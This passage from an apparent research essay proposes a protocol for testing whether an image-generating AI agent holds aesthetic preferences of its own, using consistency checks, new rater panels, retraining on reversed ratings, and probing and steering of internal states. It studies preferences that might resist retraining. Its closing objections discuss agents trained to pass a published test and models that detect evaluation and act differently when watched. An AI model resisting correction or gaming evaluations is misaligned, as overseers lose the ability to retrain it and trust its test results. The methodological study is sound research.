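If the drafts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.84. It would be wider if many drafts were versions of the same page. Kappa would be undefined for an agent that kept everything on both passes, because the formula would divide zero by zero. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the agent wasn't dissatisfied with anything.

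A kappa of 0.74 shows that the rejections are fairly stable, but it doesn't show where they came from. An aesthetic scorer with a fixed cut-off would get an even higher kappa, although it only predicts ratings. To interpret the result, the researchers also need designers to judge the same drafts twice, with the same freedom to keep them all.

### Step two: subtracting the raters and the reference model

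The researchers next try to predict the agent's decisions without assuming that it has any taste. They ask people with the same background as the training raters to score every draft. These ratings must be new, so that the agent can't have learned them. The researchers also have the reference model make several hundred pages for each brief, and count how often each look appears. Then they fit a logistic model:

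$$\ln\frac{P(\text{keep } i)}{P(\text{reject } i)} = a + b\,h_i + c\ln q_i + \sum_k g_k f_{ik}$$

For draft $i$, $h_i$ is the average human rating, $q_i$ is the reference model's probability of producing that look, and each $f_{ik}$ is a visual feature, such as saturation or the amount of empty space. Fitting the equation gives the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and the $g_k$. The equation uses the logarithm of $q_i$ to match the tuning formula, which adds the reward to the reference model's log-odds.

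The residual preference is what the visual features still explain, provided that the pattern is consistent. The features must improve predictions for drafts left out of the fitting, and their effects must keep the same direction when the wording or setting changes. If empty space helps a draft survive in one half of the data but not the other, the effect is probably noise.

No list of features will be complete. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) explains aesthetic scores in terms of named concepts, but acknowledges that subtle factors beyond them often influence people's judgements. An agent may also respond to something hard to name. A small residual is therefore weaker evidence than a large one, because it may mean either that the agent has no taste of its own or that the researchers measured the wrong features.

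A residual can also appear when the agent has no taste of its own, because the researchers have missed part of the raters' taste. Suppose that an agent copies its raters perfectly, and that their true opinion of a page has a correlation $\rho$ with muted colours. The researchers know that opinion only through a panel whose average rating has reliability $R$. In a linear version of the model, with every quantity in standard deviations, the false preference for muted colours comes out as

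$$g = \frac{\rho\,(1-R)}{1-R\rho^2}$$

The measured preference for muted colours should be zero, but it is 0.21 with $\rho = 0.5$ and the reliability of 0.64 that Deng and colleagues' panels of three designers achieved. This false preference appears because muted colours help to predict the part of the raters' opinion that the noisy average missed. A panel of about 32 designers per draft would have a reliability of 0.95 and reduce the false preference to 0.03.

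Adding more raters won't help if their taste differs from the original raters'. Averaging the ratings can also hide groups with opposite tastes. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) used simple linear models to predict individual people's ratings from a vision-language model's internal states. A model that carries this much information about individual tastes could easily pick up the taste of one group of raters, so researchers running the test should enter each group's ratings separately.

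Replacing the panel with a reward model would save money but make the problem worse. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often widely used reward models agree with people's choices in ImageRewardDB, a collection of human preferences. PickScore agrees on 61.6% of pairs, ImageReward on 65.1% and HPSv3 on 66.8%.

Researchers also need to test the method on systems whose taste they already know. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) shows how to create such a taste. It scores images on qualities such as colourfulness and predicted appeal, combines the scores with known weights, and labels the higher-scoring image in each pair as the preferred one. Researchers could train a copy of the agent on similar labels that favour colourful images, a preference the raters don't share, and check that the model detects it. They could train another copy on the raters'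 choices alone. If that copy also shows a residual, the panel is too small or too unlike the original raters.

### Step three: changing the ratings

Even when human ratings predict the agent's choices almost perfectly, they may not be the cause of those choices. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) predicted the average beauty ratings of 900 images from the internal features of neural networks, even though the networks had never been trained on aesthetic judgements. To test whether the ratings cause the agent's choices, researchers have to change the ratings and see whether the choices change too.

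The researchers make four copies of one reference model. They tune one on the original raters' choices, one on the same choices reversed, and one on coin flips, and they leave the fourth without any preference tuning. They should reverse choices only for pairs in which both images are technically correct. Otherwise the reversed copy will learn to make six-fingered hands and broken menus. The coin flips provide the same amount of training but no information about taste, so any difference between the coin-flip copy and the untuned one comes from the training process itself.

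The tuning formula predicts how the copies should differ. Let $\ell$ be the reference model's lean towards evening light over midday sun, in log-odds, and let $d$ be what ideal tuning on the original ratings adds to it. Reversing every choice changes the sign of every reward difference, so the leans should be

$$\text{original: } \ell + d \qquad \text{reversed: } \ell - d \qquad \text{random or none: } \ell$$

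Suppose the untuned copy picks evening light 60% of the time and the copy trained on the original ratings picks it 80% of the time. The ratings have raised the log-odds of picking evening light by 0.98, from 0.41 to 1.39. If the ratings are reversed and training is otherwise identical, the log-odds should fall to −0.58, a 36% chance of picking evening light. If that copy picks it 55% of the time, the reversed ratings have shifted the log-odds by only about a fifth of the predicted amount.

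A result like this would suggest resistance, but it could also mean that the copy is bad at rendering midday sun. The researchers can check by asking for midday sun outright. They should write those requests by hand, because the model that rewrote prompts for Guo and colleagues sometimes added changes in appearance that they hadn't selected.

A copy trained on reversed ratings from the start never had the original taste, so it can't show whether that taste would survive retraining. To test this, the researchers take the copy trained on the original ratings and retrain it on the reversed ones. During the retraining, they need to track other habits of similar strength, such as a favourite camera height. They can also create some habits themselves, for instance by first training the model to put thin borders around pictures 80% of the time. If the taste for evening light fades as fast as the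 borders do, it is behaving like any other trained habit.

Every condition needs several training runs because results can vary between runs. In one setting of the owl experiment by Kim and colleagues, students of the owl-loving curators moved away from owls by 0.216, the opposite of the usual result. When the researchers repeated that setting, the difference was 0.022 in the usual direction. They also excluded students whose accuracy on questions about pictures fell more than 10 percentage points below the original model's, a sensible rule here too. No model under test, and no close relative of one, should help choose the training data, because it could pass on its own preference.

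The researchers then repeat the whole experiment with reference models trained on different pictures, for example one on professional photographs and another on casual snapshots. A lean that survives the change could come from the architecture, the way the network's parts fit together, or from something the collections have in common. A generator that compresses pictures into a coarse grid, for instance, might lose fine texture and produce smooth skin whatever it was trained on. *Representing Beauty* claims that models trained on separate data come to represent aesthetic images in more similar ways than unaesthetic ones. A lean might therefore also survive because people everywhere photograph similar subjects, such as sunsets. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to change the architecture as well.

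The main hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Random or no ratings | Reversed ratings from the start | Original copy retrained on reversed ratings | Different pretraining images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy | Lean disappears | Lean reverses | Lean reverses | Lean depends on the ratings, not the images |
| Inherited habit of the data | Lean remains | Lean shifts as the formula predicts | Lean fades as fast as similar habits | Lean changes with the images |
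| By-product of architecture | Lean remains | Lean shifts as the formula predicts | Lean fades as fast as similar habits | Lean remains until the architecture changes |
| Preference that resists retraining | No firm prediction | Lean may shift less than predicted | Lean outlasts similar habits | No firm prediction |

Resistance is a claim about whether a preference lasts, so it could accompany any of the three origins. An agent might get its preference for empty space entirely from raters and then keep it when new raters reward clutter. Mixed results are also likely. In the evening-light example, the ratings account for 0.98 of a total lean of 1.39, and the reference model accounts for the rest. Reporting these shares would be more accurate than choosing a single hypothesis.

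### Step four: costs, new media and pushback

A tendency that passes the earlier steps could still be trivial. To find out how strong it is, the researchers can limit the time the agent has to act on it. They might give the agent 20 rounds to finish ten pages, so that each draft it discards leaves less time for the other pages, then reduce the number of rounds until it stops discarding drafts. The limit should affect every look equally, unless the researchers want to measure how much extra work the agent will accept for its favourite.

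The lean should also carry over to other media. The researchers use the feature weights $g_k$ from the web pages, unchanged, to predict the agent's choices among photographs, posters and furnished rooms. A lean towards empty space that appears only in web pages may come from a coding convention. People should take the same test, since a designer who likes sparse pages may well live in a cluttered flat.

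When the agent rejects a draft, the researchers push back in one of two ways. They either insist that the draft is good, without giving a reason, and ask the agent to reconsider, or they point out something visible in it, such as a diagonal that links the heading to the photograph. They then look at the agent's next choices in a new session that doesn't include the conversation. An agent with taste should keep its original judgement more often after the first kind of reply than after the second.

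### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal states and check whether its choices change accordingly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for written tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two language models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score each task, and fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict the scores. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

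A probe like this might only detect what a task is about. To test this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmless tasks 4.52 higher than harmful ones, but now it scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher. A comparison probe built on a separate text model showed no such reversal. The researchers then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma would choose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push towards it. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

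For images, researchers have mostly probed models' internal states without intervening on them. Ryu and Yanaka probed Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 for aesthetic qualities that people had rated in photographs. The best correlations were 0.73 for the overall score and 0.70 for vivid colour, but only 0.29 for the rule of thirds, a guideline for placing the subject off-centre. The models' internal states therefore contain a good deal of aesthetic information, but these correlations don't show whether the models use it when they choose.

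*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) shows why the difference matters. It identified 27,122 neurons in a language model whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated prose. Removing these neurons often improved the model's own prose. Some of the neurons may have been active because they suppress literary writing in the model's output.

The closest causal work on visual style is *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided artworks into 16 patches and found internal concepts that a vision-language model associated with styles such as Baroque or Cubism. Blurring the four patches most closely tied to the correct style lowered the model's probability of naming that style more than blurring four random patches did, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases. The experiment tested how the model recognises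 styles, so it doesn't show whether the model prefers any of them.

It also reports that six art historians on the team judged most of the concepts relevant but found that the model relied too much on what a picture shows. For example, the model associated trees and forests with Romanticism far more strongly than they did. An agent that seems to prefer Romantic painting might just be choosing pictures of trees, so the drafts in a preference test should show the same subject in different styles.

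A test for aesthetic preference could combine these methods. The researchers would fit one probe to the human ratings and another to the agent's residual choices. While the agent compares two drafts, they would add the residual direction to its activations for one draft and subtract it from those for the other. If that direction drives the choice, the agent should switch. The researchers would also need to try random directions of the same size as a control. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used such controls when adding emotion directions to vision-language models, and also checked that the effect was specific to the matched emotion. In one case, that emotion's log-probability rose by 5.34 while the average for the other emotions fell by 1.55. An aesthetic direction should likewise change which draft the agent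 keeps without changing its assessment of whether the menu works.

Successful steering wouldn't show where the preference came from, because a learned proxy could drive choices through the same kind of direction. Removing the ratings direction is a better test of the proxy view. If the agent's lean disappears while its other abilities stay intact, the lean probably depended on the agent's internal estimate of what people like. A lean that remains is weaker evidence against the proxy view, because the agent might still have another copy of the estimate. Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that tracked the same preferences.

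Image generators allow similar interventions. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *D-Scope* (2026) use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *D-Scope* also turns a chosen feature into a direction that researchers can add during generation. Since a generator has no choice to switch, researchers could instead suppress a feature for evening light and check whether the light returns through other features.

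### Objections to the protocol

The retraining step is expensive because five training conditions, three runs of each and two sets of pretraining images make 30 copies of the model. Few groups could afford that unless the model is small, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones. The intervention that moved nearly all of Gemma's choices had no comparable effect on the much larger Qwen model, though Gilg and colleagues suspect that Qwen's different architecture may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues found stronger preferences in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.51 for their questions, so the lack of a residual preference in a small model would be weak evidence about a large one. But the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL that Ryu and Yanaka probed each did best on some aesthetic qualities. Researchers could run the protocol at three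 sizes to see whether the residual preference grows, though extrapolating to the largest systems would still be a guess.

Outsiders also lack the training data, the original ratings and usually the reference model. They can still run the rejection test, subtract a new panel's ratings, and test the agent with penalties and pushback. This could establish that the agent has a stable lean that the panel doesn't share, but not where the lean came from. To find that out, they would need an open model with a released raw version, such as Krea 2, or a developer's cooperation. A developer that ran the retraining would have a commercial interest in the answer, so outside researchers should choose which leans to test and receive all the retrained copies, including those with uninteresting results.

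Developers could also train an agent to pass a published test. It wouldn't be hard to teach it to reject 30% of drafts consistently, and a company that markets its agent's taste has a reason to do so. The researchers can publish the method but keep the drafts secret and replace them after each use. The agent may still recognise the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models can often detect when they are being evaluated. They worry less about this in their own experiments because the models had to do the work they chose and most choices had no obvious right answer. In an aesthetic test, rejecting a draft could seem like the right answer if the agent has learned that discerning designers reject things. Comparing its rejections in the test with those in ordinary use would help to show whether it behaves differently when tested.

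The most serious objection is that resistance to retraining may only be inertia. Some training methods reward a generator only for images it makes. If tuning has reduced midday sun to 5% of its output, a group of eight images will include at least one midday picture about 34% of the time. At 1% of output, that falls to about 8%. The generator then keeps producing evening light because it rarely makes a midday picture for the new ratings to reward. Comparing it with planted habits will expose this problem only if the alternatives to those habits are just as rare. The researchers should also retrain a copy with a method such as Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs of existing images and so doesn't need the generator to produce midday sun first.

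Another check is to compare what an agent makes with what it picks. Suppose retraining succeeds and the agent now designs the crowded pages that the new ratings reward. If it still rejects other designers' crowded pages and keeps the sparse ones, a leftover habit of production can't be the reason, because that habit has gone. But its habits of judgement may have been slower to change. To rule that out, the researchers would have to continue retraining, now on its judgements as well, and compare its lean towards sparse pages with planted habits of judgement that began equally strong.
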